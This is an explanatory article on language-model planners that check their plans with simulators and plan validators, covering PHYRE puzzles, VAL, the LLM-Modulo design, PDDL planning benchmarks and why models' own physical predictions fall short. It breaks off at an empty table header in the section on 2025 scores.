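# Language-model planners that check their plans in a simulator: what limits them

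## How a language model and a simulator work together on a plan

A language-model planner is a large language model, alone or inside an agent program, that proposes a sequence of actions or a design to reach a goal. The goal might be to stack plates with a robot arm, photograph a list of sites from a satellite, or shape a bracket that carries a given load. The proposal is text, such as a list of steps, a set of coordinates, or a short program. Whether it works depends on facts that the text does not contain, such as how far a plate slides when it lands, and language models often misjudge these.

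A common remedy is to run the proposal in a simulator, a program that computes how a modelled system changes over time under given actions. Adding a pass criterion, such as "the plate is still on the stack after five seconds", makes the simulator a verifier, which is any program that accepts or rejects a proposal. A proposal that hasn't been checked yet is a candidate, and one run of the simulator on one candidate is a simulator call. If the candidate fails, the model gets some account of the failure and tries again. This cycle is called a verifier loop, and it ends when a candidate passes or the budget runs out.

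### A puzzle with one missing ball

*PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) is a set of 5,000 small physics puzzles for testing machine-learning systems, and these puzzles contain all the parts of planning with a simulator. In one example, a green ball rests on a ledge in a two-dimensional scene, with a blue ball somewhere below and a few fixed black bars. The solver tries to make the green ball touch the blue one by adding a single red ball, choosing its horizontal position, vertical position and radius. When the simulation starts, the red ball falls and knocks the green ball off the ledge, and the green ball may then roll up against the blue one.

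The solver must place the red ball wholly inside the scene without overlapping anything. The simulator rejects any other placement and does not count the attempt. The solver cannot intervene once the run begins. It succeeds if the green and blue balls touch for at least three seconds before the time limit. Otherwise, the scene resets and the solver may try again, knowing that the attempt failed and with images of what happened. In a harder set of puzzles, the solver must add two balls.

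The simulated world is deterministic, so the same placement always gives the same result, but finding a good placement is still hard. *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (2020) shows a task in which a small shift turns a miss into a solution, and Bakhtin and colleagues set the difficulty of the one-ball puzzles so that random guessing takes up to 10,000 attempts on average. A person can often see at a glance that the red ball should land on the left side of the green one, but solving the puzzle also requires choosing values for the three numbers that specify the placement.

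### Once round the loop

Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepPHY*, gave 1,000 of the one-ball puzzles to vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. The task description was a prompt with a key to the colours, the goal, a picture of the scene, and a second copy of the picture under a numbered grid of five by five cells. The model had to answer with a cell and one of five sizes, for example "Cell: 17, Radius: 3", which left it 125 possible candidates. The simulator ran the answer and returned a verdict. After a failure, the next prompt listed the earlier choices, marked each as failed or invalid, attached an image from the failed run, and told the model not to repeat itself. The loop stopped at the first success or after ten attempts. In outline:

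```
history = empty list
repeat up to N times:
    candidate = model's proposal, given the task and the history
    run       = simulator's account of what the candidate leads to
    if run meets the pass criterion:
        return candidate
    feedback  = report on the failure
    add (candidate, feedback) to history
return "no plan found"
```

The task description and the pass criterion are written separately and may differ. PHYRE requires the balls to stay in contact for three seconds, but the prompt that Xu and colleagues used gives the goal as physical contact and omits the duration. A model could therefore follow its instructions exactly and still fail because the balls touched too briefly.

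The budget N and the level of detail in the feedback vary between systems. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) allowed 25 turns in Interphyre, a newer set of puzzles with PHYRE's level designs, and let the model trace where things would land before it committed to a placement. In one puzzle, a red ball drops onto the arm of a catapult and flings a green ball towards a target at horizontal position 3.50. The agent, which had notes from earlier puzzles, first tried a drop height of −0.5, and the green ball landed too far away, at 4.78. A drop from 0.0 sent it to −0.92, behind the catapult, so half a unit of height had moved the landing point by 5.7 units. The agent then tried the midpoint, −0.25, which gave 3.29. It accepted that as close enough, and the placement passed the full simulation. The episode took six iterations.

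Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to measure physical reasoning, and a brute-force search would have spoiled the measurement. They therefore discouraged entrants from having an agent search for a solution in the real simulator before submitting one. An engineer who only wants the plates stacked can call the simulator as often as time and money allow.

### Soundness and completeness

In planning theory, a method such as this loop is sound if every plan it returns solves the task. It is complete if it returns a plan whenever one exists.

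Soundness comes from the verifier. A sound verifier never accepts a candidate that fails the stated requirements. The loop returns only candidates that the verifier accepts, so everything it returns meets the requirements, however poor the model is. This would be true even if the model guessed at random, although the loop would then be slow.

Completeness depends on the model because the verifier checks only the candidates it is given. If the model never proposes a working candidate, the loop uses up its budget without finding a solution, even when one exists. Let p be the single-attempt success rate, the probability that one candidate, proposed without feedback, actually solves the task. When p is zero, repetition alone never helps, and the loop can succeed only if feedback leads the model to candidates it would not otherwise propose. The verifier can also make the loop incomplete, since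 a verifier that rejects every candidate is sound but prevents the loop from ever returning a solution.

Even the format of the answer can make a loop incomplete, meaning that it can miss a solution that exists. Bakhtin and colleagues counted a one-ball task as solvable if more than about one in 100,000 random valid placements solved it and still did so after a shift of half a pixel. When solutions are that rare, a grid of 125 choices may contain none for some puzzles, and then no model can pass, however good its physics.

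### Four kinds of checker

A guarantee from a verifier covers only the faults that the verifier can detect. Four kinds of program commonly do the checking for language-model planners:

| Checker | What it works out | A fault it can catch | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic plan validator | Whether each action's stated conditions hold, and whether the final state meets the goal | The plan unloads a parcel from a truck that has not arrived | The parcel is wider than the truck's door, and nobody wrote widths into the model |
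| Motion planner | Whether a robot arm can reach a position along a path free of collisions | A shelf blocks the elbow | The cup tips over once the gripper lets go |
| Physics engine | Forces, contacts and movement, one small time step after another | The green ball stops short of the blue one | The real floor is stickier than the simulated one |
| Domain model, such as orbital mechanics | The equations of one field | A satellite's manoeuvre needs more fuel than the tank holds | The antenna jams |

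Symbolic validators are the strictest of the four. They work on tasks written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard formal notation for planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) explain in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that a PDDL task has two files. The domain file lists the types of object, the relations that can hold between them and the available actions. The task file names the objects, the starting state and the goal. In their example, a truck is in Paris with a package for London. The action "drive" has preconditions (the truck is in the first city, and the two cities are connected) and an effect (the truck is now in the second city).

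The best-known plan validator is VAL. In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) report that it was first used in the International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. VAL goes through a plan one action at a time. If an action's preconditions hold in the current state, VAL applies the action's effects and moves on; if they don't, the plan is invalid. After the last action, VAL checks whether the resulting state satisfies the goal. For a flawed plan, it also prints repair advice, which a verifier loop can pass back to the model.

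VAL's verdict is exact relative to the two files, but exactness is harder to achieve when quantities change continuously. Howey and colleagues give the example of a battery whose charge follows a set of differential equations and must never drop below a minimum. The charge could dip between the start and the end, so the validator has to find every point where the curve crosses the limit. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, accepted only methods that guarantee to find all such points, and wrote that "it is not acceptable to trade in accuracy for speed of validation". This meant restricting the equations to linear ones, or polynomials under further limits. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (2011) proves that no program can validate every possible plan in PDDL+, a richer version of the language with processes and events that the plan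 does not list. Numerical simulation can validate PDDL+ plans under restrictions that still cover realistic tasks.

A physics engine trades accuracy for speed. PHYRE runs on Box2D (*Causal-PIK*, 2025), which uses approximate methods partly for performance and partly because some differential equations have no known solution, according to its documentation. In Box2D, rigid joints give a little, and moving bodies may overlap for a few time steps. For good quality, the manual recommends time steps of 1/60 of a second, each with four sub-steps.

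The error is easy to calculate for a falling ball. Box2D uses semi-implicit Euler. At each step of length h, it adds gh to the speed, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and then moves the body at the new speed for time h. Over a time t, the ball falls ½gt² + ½gth, when it should fall ½gt². With g at 9.8 metres per second squared and h at 1/60 of a second, a ball that should drop 4.90 metres in one second drops 4.98. Splitting each step into four sub-steps cuts the excess from about 8 centimetres to 2. Players wouldn't notice this error in a game, but it can change whether a plan passes the check in a task where a small shift separates a hit from a miss.

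PHYRE's puzzles have no physics other than that of the Box2D engine, so none of this is an error there, and a candidate that passes is a true solution. With a robot, the engine only partly matches the real world. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), a survey of the simulators in use, describes how each engine relaxes the physical laws. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a part that has to fit tightly, which a soft contact model can let slide into place when the real part would bind. The loop then returns a false approval, meaning that the verifier accepts a candidate that does not solve the task.

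Motion planners and domain models also combine exact and approximate calculations. PHYRE's rule against overlaps is a simple version of the motion planner's test, since it is purely geometric and applies before the physics starts. A full motion planner has to search for a path, and many stop at a time limit. Any path it finds is valid if its map of the room is right, but it may miss a path that exists because it searched too little. In orbital mechanics, an exact formula describes the paths of two bodies under gravity alone, but the program has to approximate when it includes drag from the upper atmosphere.

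### The LLM-Modulo proposal

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) gave the clearest early statement of this division of labour in *Position*. In their design, called LLM-Modulo after a technique in automated logic, a language model generates candidate plans and "critics" test them. Hard critics check correctness, such as causal order, timing and the use of resources, and a plan must pass all of them before the system outputs it. VAL can serve as a hard critic for PDDL tasks, and so can a simulator, although *Position* points out that somebody has to write the simulator. Soft critics judge style and preference, and can themselves be language models.

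A reformulator and a controller connect the model to its critics. The reformulator translates candidate plans into the notation that each critic accepts. The controller combines the criticisms into the next prompt, and can also steer the model towards a different region of possible plans, which helps completeness. The criticism may be a bare "try again", one fault, a full list of faults, or a suggested repair. People help to write the domain model and clarify the problem, but they stay out of the inner loop because repeated prompting would take too much of their time and because a person who knows the answer can unknowingly steer the model to it. The questioners of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums, gave away the answers in this way.

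In early tests with VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 reached 82% in Blocksworld, a standard task about stacking blocks, and 70% in a logistics task. Its accuracy was only about 10% in a version of Blocksworld with disguised names. VAL applied the same standard in every test, but the model seldom produced a workable plan when the names were disguised. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to scheduling problems, with one critic checking the answer's format before others checked its content, and a limit of ten rounds. On travel itineraries, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8.3% to 23.9%. The system returned only itineraries that satisfied the critics, and returned none for about three requests in four.

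Kambhampati and colleagues based the design on the strong claim that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. Corrêa and colleagues have since challenged the claim about planning. In their tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved more PDDL tasks than leading classical planners, which are search programs that find action sequences from a formal description without any language model. Corrêa's team still ran every plan the model produced through VAL and rejected those that failed.

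## What the language model contributes: the outline of a plan

A plan for a robot has an outline and a set of numbers. The outline lists the steps in order: take the cup off the plate, pick up the plate, put it in the rack. The numbers specify where the gripper closes, how far the plate tilts and how fast the arm moves. Language models have become good at writing outlines. Their first guesses at the numbers are often useful, but they usually need to be checked before a robot can act on them.

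In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that even an outline of a plan takes two abilities. The first is knowing which actions exist, what each one requires and changes, and how people usually go about the task. The second is assembling this knowledge into a sequence in which no step spoils a later one. They credited language models with the first ability but not the second. They thought other researchers had confused the two, which is easy to do when nobody intends to execute the plan line by line, as with a wedding plan.

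### Common sense and plain-language goals

Much of what a planner needs to know isn't in the request. Someone who asks a robot to clear the table doesn't add that a full glass must stay upright. In older AI systems, specialists called knowledge engineers wrote such facts by hand. Kambhampati and colleagues see the language model as a replacement for these specialists, with broad knowledge but no guarantee that any particular fact is right.

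Language models can also turn a plain request into a formal goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested this on 90 goals, many of them for video games. More than half came from people who had never used PDDL and had not seen the domain files. A typical formal goal is that player 1 has made a pulse tank and holds at least 1,000 units of resources. Half of the 90 could not be expressed in PDDL using the domain supplied, and for those the correct answer was to say so. Accuracy for six models from 2025 ranged from 92% (GPT-4.1) to 96% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). In total, the six models wrote a formal goal 18 times for a request that had no PDDL equivalent, and 9 times rejected a goal that PDDL could express.

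Results are much worse on *Planetarium*, another benchmark for translation into PDDL. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that over 96% of the output on it was well formed, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. Much of the gap is probably due to the difference in tasks, since Planetarium requires a whole task file, including the objects and the starting state, while Balyo and colleagues supplied everything except the goal. A mistranslated goal is hard to catch later, because VAL compares a plan only with the goal in the task file.

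### "LLMs can't plan"

The argument that language models cannot assemble a plan was based on tests from 2022 to 2024. Kambhampati's group gave models tasks like those in planning competitions and used a program to check the answers. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal.

Scores on plain Blocksworld were higher by 2024, when Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, solved 59.3% of 600 tasks without seeing a worked example. The group then disguised the names of the actions and objects, which leaves the logic of a task unchanged and makes no difference to a classical planner. Claude 3 Opus solved none of the 600 disguised tasks, again without an example. GPT-4 had the highest score on the disguised tasks, 4.3%, among six models tested with and without an example.

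Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly retrieving approximate versions of plans from their training data. They also found that the models produced more working plans when the tasks were relaxed so that actions no longer interfered with each other. This suggested that the models could identify relevant actions but could not track how one affected the next.

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did better. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems in five PDDL domains. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode on, each solved 63.4%. Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, solved 97.85%. o1 and Claude both solved every problem about stacking blocks or running an elevator. In a domain about a robot bartender, which must keep its glasses clean and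 its hands free, the best model, o1, solved 28.6%. No model solved more than one of the 19 problems about tidying a house.

### The 360-task study

Corrêa and colleagues, who challenged the claim that language models can't plan, tested them on much longer tasks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. In Blocksworld, a commonly used earlier test had at most 5 blocks and plans of up to 16 steps. The new tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans were over 1,000 steps long.

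Each prompt contained the domain file, the task file, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt per task and could not run code or use any other tool. VAL checked the plans afterwards. Each classical planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

The table shows how many tasks three of the systems solved in each domain, out of 45 per domain. Scorpion Maidu was the strongest of the three classical planners in the study. The last column gives Gemini 3.1 Pro's results after Corrêa's team replaced every name with a random string.

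| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
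| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Models improved quickly between generations. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, a narrow lead for a test with one attempt per task, and the gap varied widely between domains. The model was 36 tasks ahead in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions many times, but 31 behind in Rovers, Sokoban and Miconic.

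The gap was widest in Rovers, in which several vehicles together collect samples, take pictures and send back data. LAMA, another classical planner, solved 34 of these tasks, more than twice as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Sokoban, the agent can push boxes but can't pull them, so one careless push may make the task impossible. Miconic has simple rules, and all three classical planners solved every task. Language models probably find it hard because the plans are long, since a task may involve hundreds of passengers, although GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps.

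Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks with the names scrambled. GPT-5 fell further, from 205 to 152, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 to 93. Familiar words therefore still help, but the best model's performance no longer collapses without them, the way every model's did in 2024.

Corrêa's team also checked whether Gemini 3.1 Pro was recalling tasks from its training. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, so memory may have helped there. It never recognised the other four domains, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks across them with scrambled names than with real ones. In Transport it solved four more tasks with scrambled names, which suggests how much chance affects such counts.

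These results overturn the claim that language models can't produce long valid plans by themselves. The models are still unreliable, though, since Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks. The study also accepted any valid plan, however long, and left out tasks with durations or numerical quantities.

The language models needed far more computing resources than the classical planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. An engineer who already has correct PDDL files would therefore usually start with a classical planner. A language model is more useful when nobody has written the files or when the request is incomplete.

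### Weakness at looking ahead

Models of the same period did badly at a much smaller problem. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (November 2025) gave four models 50 instances of the 8-puzzle, in which the solver slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. The models could not run code. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% when the prompt included examples of a simple search method. GPT-5-mini reached 8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Many attempts ended with an illegal move because the model had lost track of where the tiles were.

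The researchers then gave the models up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, starting from the last valid position. When told what the error was and how long the shortest solution was, GPT-5-Thinking raised its total to 68% of the puzzles. The puzzles it solved took an average of 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) each.

In a final test, a program listed the legal moves and each model only had to pick one, up to 50 times per puzzle. None solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every trial.

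Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence of weak planning, but each prompt showed only the current position, the legal moves and the previous move. The model had no record of earlier positions or of any plan it had been following, and a model that must start afresh at every move can easily return to positions it has already visited. The 30% and 68% results are better evidence because the model could write out a whole solution.

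GPT-5 solved many far longer tasks for Corrêa's team, and one likely reason is that those tasks can be solved by following a set procedure. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks, which works however many blocks there are. In the 8-puzzle, moving one tile into place usually displaces others, so the solver has to look several moves ahead. An ordinary search program can do this easily because the puzzle has only 181,440 solvable positions.

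In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues argue that such uneven results reflect two separate abilities. They used 1,040 questions of eight types about PDDL tasks. Some types concern a single step, such as whether an action is possible now or what state it will produce. Others concern everything that could happen, such as whether a fact can ever become true or which facts must hold at some point in every successful plan.

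They then fitted statistical models of the kind that examiners use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. If planning were a single ability, one number per language model would describe the results well. A version with two abilities described them better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

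where θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because the two terms multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

Huang and colleagues distinguish operational reasoning, which covers single steps, from structural enumeration, which covers the whole range of possible states. Operational reasoning improved with larger models and longer reasoning, but structural enumeration hardly changed. The models averaged about 3% on the hardest type of question, about whether actions can ever become possible.

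In a further experiment, Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, answered 56.9% of the questions about reachable facts correctly. Its score rose to 70.0% when the prompt included a complete list of what was reachable. It fell to 35.4% when the model had to write a program to produce the list, mostly because the program described the task wrongly or searched it incorrectly. The model was much better at using the list than at producing it, which is an argument for having a separate program produce it.

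The study tested only open models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it doesn't prove that the largest models have the same limit. Its result is consistent, though, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakness in Sokoban, where a planner must foresee which pushes lead to a dead end.

### Choosing the numbers

Each choice in a standard PDDL task comes from a finite list, such as which block to lift or which city to drive to. A robot arm also has to choose values from a continuous range. *LLM³* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied this with GPT-4 Turbo and a simulated arm that packed boxes into a basket. The action "place" takes three numbers, two for the position and one for the rotation. A motion planner then checks each move. Its searches are slow, so the number of calls to it is a good measure of computing time.

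In one experiment, the order of the eight steps was fixed, and only the positions of the four boxes still had to be chosen. The table gives averages over 50 runs of each method.

| Who chose the positions | Rounds needed | Motion-planner calls |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice within the basket | 109.6 | 663.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10.8 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with reports on failed attempts | 7.9 | 53.2 |

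If each round without feedback was an independent attempt, these averages imply a single-attempt success rate of about 0.9% for random choice and 9% for GPT-4 Turbo. The model's guesses therefore succeeded about ten times as often as random ones, but still failed about nine times in ten. Random choice was also a weak baseline, because it ignored the boxes already in the basket when picking each position. A short hand-written rule against overlaps would have been harder to beat.

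Wang and colleagues give success rates for GPT-4 Turbo on the full problem, where it chose the steps as well as the positions and had at most 20 rounds, but they give none for random choice. When GPT-4 Turbo replanned from scratch after each failure, it succeeded in all ten attempts at medium difficulty with reports from the motion planner, and in six without them. With the largest boxes, it succeeded in seven attempts with reports and five without. Where the basket was partly out of the arm's reach, it succeeded in six or seven with reports and three to five without. Ten attempts per setting is a small sample, but the reports never lowered the success rate.

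Mendez-Mendez (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning*, compared language models with a much stronger baseline, planners that engineers had built for such problems. He used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini to replace different parts of these planners in 16 combinations, and ran 13,750 tests, each limited to five minutes. No combination did significantly better than the engineered planners in any domain, and the engineered planners were much faster. The models were surprisingly good at proposing positions. When Gemini 3 Flash proposed them, one combination matched the best planner on every task except those with planetary rovers.

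Two of his domains show how much depends on what the symbolic rules include. In one, the robot packs boxes onto a small surface, and any sequence that satisfies the written preconditions can work if the positions are right. The Gemini models usually wrote good sequences there. In the other, a red box blocks the robot's way to the nearest blue box, but no precondition requires the robot to move the red box first. Most combinations in which the model wrote only the sequence struggled here.

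Adding the geometry to the prompt didn't solve the problem. Models that answered without a thinking phase then made more mistakes in the symbolic part, such as picking up an object before moving to it.

A plan that ignores geometry can start well and fail later. *Text2Motion*, a 2023 system, checks whether a whole sequence of steps is geometrically possible before the robot begins. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compares it with methods that choose one step at a time without this check. Those methods completed many sub-goals but rarely the whole task, because an early placement could make a later step impossible.

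A planner can also treat the model's outline as a suggestion. Kalluraya and Kantaros (2026) studied a robot that must build steps out of blocks to reach a high surface in *Making Infeasible Tasks Feasible*. A language model proposes which blocks to move and in what order, and a sampling program searches for positions that work, favouring the model's suggestions without ruling out alternatives. A bad outline may slow the search, but Kalluraya and Kantaros prove that with any outline, the chance of finding a solution, if one exists, approaches certainty as the search continues.

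### Written rules and computed effects

Newer models still need to test their programs. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to write programs that control simulated robots in 28 environments. In one condition, the model had the simulator's full source code in its prompt but could not run anything, and its thinking mode was off. Its first programs averaged about 7% overall and scored 0%, rounded to the nearest point, in 17 environments. An agent that used the same model with more thinking and could run experiments averaged 74% without seeing the source code.

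One of those agents wrote a geometric model of a commercial robot arm from memory, with no internet access, and used it to predict where a cube in the gripper would be. Its predictions were typically off by 38.9 millimetres. The agent then moved the simulated arm to several positions, compared the results with its predictions and adjusted six numbers that described the arm's mounting and its grip on the cube. The error on those test positions fell to 1.8 millimetres. The recalled model was a good starting point because it had the right form and needed only a few measurements to correct it.

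Some of the programs written without testing probably failed because of ordinary bugs. Missing information can't be the main explanation of the failures, because the source code contained the rules of the simulated world. Applying those rules takes much more calculation than applying the rules of a PDDL task.

Exact symbolic rules make each step easy to work out, although the whole task can still be hard, as the 8-puzzle and Sokoban show. For example, if a truck drives to London, one line in the domain file determines its new location. Where a ball lands after a catapult throws it depends on hundreds of small time steps, each starting from the result of the one before, so a model that only reads the rules has to estimate the landing point.

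## Why the model's own physical predictions fall short

Language models can state and explain Newton's laws and use them to solve textbook exercises. Predicting where a particular ball will come to rest also requires applying those laws step by step, with the right masses, angles and points of contact.

### Knowing a law and computing a path

*PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models' knowledge of physics with multiple-choice questions about pictures of simple experiments. The questions covered the centre of mass, the balance of a lever, and Newton's first law (an object keeps its motion unless a force acts on it). Guessing would get about 25% right. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 70% right on the centre of mass, 76% on levers and 77.5% on the first law, where o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, got 85%.

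The models scored much higher on first-law questions about whether an object stays stable than on those about its position. GPT-5 got 95% of the stability questions right but only 60% of the position questions. GPT-4o scored 85% and 45%, and o4-mini and GPT-4 Turbo showed the same pattern. The scores appear to rest on only about 20 questions of each type, so the exact gaps mean little. But a difference is plausible, because a general rule is often enough to tell whether an object stays stable, while its position usually has to be worked out.

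Interphyre, the newer set of puzzles from Chandra and colleagues, shows how much working out a physical prediction can take. In one catapult scene, they placed the red ball so that it flung the green ball into a basket, then repeated the same placement under altered physics. The green ball overshot the basket when gravity was weaker or when materials were bouncier, and fell short when there was no friction. The laws of motion were the same each time, but each failure needed a different correction.

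Small differences between scenes also matter. In the same catapult scene, the green ball reaches the basket by bouncing off a black ball, so removing the black ball makes the shot miss. In another scene of the same level, the green ball flies straight in and the black ball is irrelevant. General knowledge of how catapults work is therefore not enough to determine which objects matter in a given scene.

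### One wrong step in a long chain

Suppose that a prediction consists of n steps, that each step is right with probability a regardless of the others, and that one wrong step spoils the result. The probability that the whole prediction is right is then aⁿ, which falls quickly:

| Accuracy per step (a) | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.9% | 0.6% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
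| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

A physics engine that runs at 60 steps per second takes 300 steps to cover five seconds.

The 59.9% figure comes from Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*. They asked GPT-4 to predict the next state after an action in 31 small text games about everyday science. Each state listed every object and its properties. For example, if the player turns on a sink with a cup in it, the sink's status changes to "on", and then the cup fills with water.

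GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77.1% of the changes that actions caused directly, such as the sink turning on, and at most 49.7% of those that the environment then made by itself, such as the cup filling. When it had to predict both together, it got at most 59.9% of the changes right. Most of its errors involved properties that require arithmetic or background knowledge, such as a temperature or the focus of a camera.

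Wang and colleagues calculate that at this rate, fewer than 1% of ten-step predictions would be right. They didn't measure this, because GPT-4 received the true state before every step and never built on its own mistakes. A real run of ten steps could go worse, since each error would feed into the next prediction. It could also go better, because nothing changes on many steps, which makes them easier to predict, and because many errors are harmless. For example, a mistake about the stove doesn't matter when the task is to fill a cup.

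Four of the researchers tried the task themselves on the five games that GPT-4 found hardest, and they got 80% of the steps right, against 49% for GPT-4. By the same formula, a person with 80% accuracy would get ten steps in a row right only 11% of the time.

A model can improve its chance of a correct prediction by taking fewer, larger steps. While a ball is in free flight, one line of algebra gives its position at any moment and replaces hundreds of small time steps. But each collision requires a new calculation that starts from the result of the previous one. A single clean drop may need only a few such calculations, while a catapult needs many more because balls push, roll and bounce on it.

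### Errors that grow by themselves

The formula aⁿ treats each step as simply right or wrong. Positions and speeds are never known exactly, so it also matters how fast a small error grows. In a chaotic system it grows exponentially. If the starting error is δ₀, the error after time t is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how quickly neighbouring paths separate. If a task can tolerate an error of Δ, the prediction is useful until about

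t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Making the starting error ten times smaller adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to this time. Each further digit of precision adds the same amount.

A ball bouncing between fixed round posts is a simple example of how quickly errors grow. Suppose the posts stand a metre apart, and the radii of the ball and a post add up to 5 centimetres. If the ball hits a post slightly off the expected point, the surface there faces a slightly different way, and the bounce doubles that difference in angle. By the time the ball reaches the next post, it is about 40 times as far off course as it was before. An error of a thousandth of a millimetre becomes more than 6 centimetres after three bounces. At one bounce per second, the error growth rate λ is about 3.7 per second, so knowing the starting position to one more digit extends an accurate prediction by only 0.6 seconds.

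Most physics puzzles end before exponential growth gets that far, but they contain sudden jumps that cause similar trouble. On Interphyre's catapult level, raising or lowering the red ball by 0.25 units usually moves the green ball's landing point by 1.5 to 2 units, in a scene ten units wide. But in some places, Chandra and colleagues' agent found what it described in its notes as a "chaotic cliff", where a change of just 0.01 units flips the outcome, probably because the ball then strikes a different object, or the same one from the other side. Near a cliff, an error of a thousandth of the scene's width can make a prediction completely wrong.

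This kind of sensitivity affects any predictor, including a simulator. But in a puzzle, the simulator has an advantage because its own arithmetic defines the right answer. A language model has to reproduce that arithmetic closely enough to get the same result wherever a small difference would change the outcome.

### A fixed amount of work per token

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. The number of layers limits how many operations a model can perform in sequence before it produces the next token. A longer calculation has to continue over more tokens, because only a written token can carry a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom. Simulating a scene without an external simulator therefore uses extra tokens, even if the model makes no mistakes.

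Writing out a five-second simulation of three moving objects would take a language model roughly 27,000 tokens. Each object in a flat scene has six changing numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for angle and one for spin. If each number takes about five tokens, three objects take 90 tokens per time step, and five seconds at 60 steps per second takes 300 steps. This doesn't count the working for collisions. Writing out each of Box2D's four sub-steps per step would raise the total to 108,000 tokens. An ordinary processor does the same arithmetic in a fraction of a second.

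Longer calculations also lower aⁿ, the chance of getting every step right, because the model can make a mistake in each number it writes. Larger time steps reduce how many numbers it has to write but make the predicted path less accurate.

If serial computation is a bottleneck, letting a model write out its reasoning should help more than making the model larger. *Beyond Static Vision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in tests with videos of flowing liquids. The models saw five frames and had to choose the next one from four options, so guessing would give 25%. The best score without a thinking phase was 39.8%, from GPT-4o. Turning on the thinking mode of GLM-4.1V, an open model, raised its score from 25.4% to 37.2%. Enlarging another open model, Qwen2-VL, to 72 billion parameters raised its score by only about four points.

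GLM-4.1V gained even more on a second task, telling whether a wrong frame had been inserted into a sequence. Its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 79.1%, where guessing gives 50%. But choosing a frame is different from computing a path, and thinking may have helped just because the models described each frame more carefully.

### Scores in 2025

DeepPHY, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues published in August 2025, measured how well models choose actions in six simulated worlds. It compared 16 vision-language models with a program that acts at random. The table gives the best result in five of the worlds when the models answered directly. It omits the sixth, Kinetix, which involves controlling motors and thrusters.

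| World | Task | Random choice | Best model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
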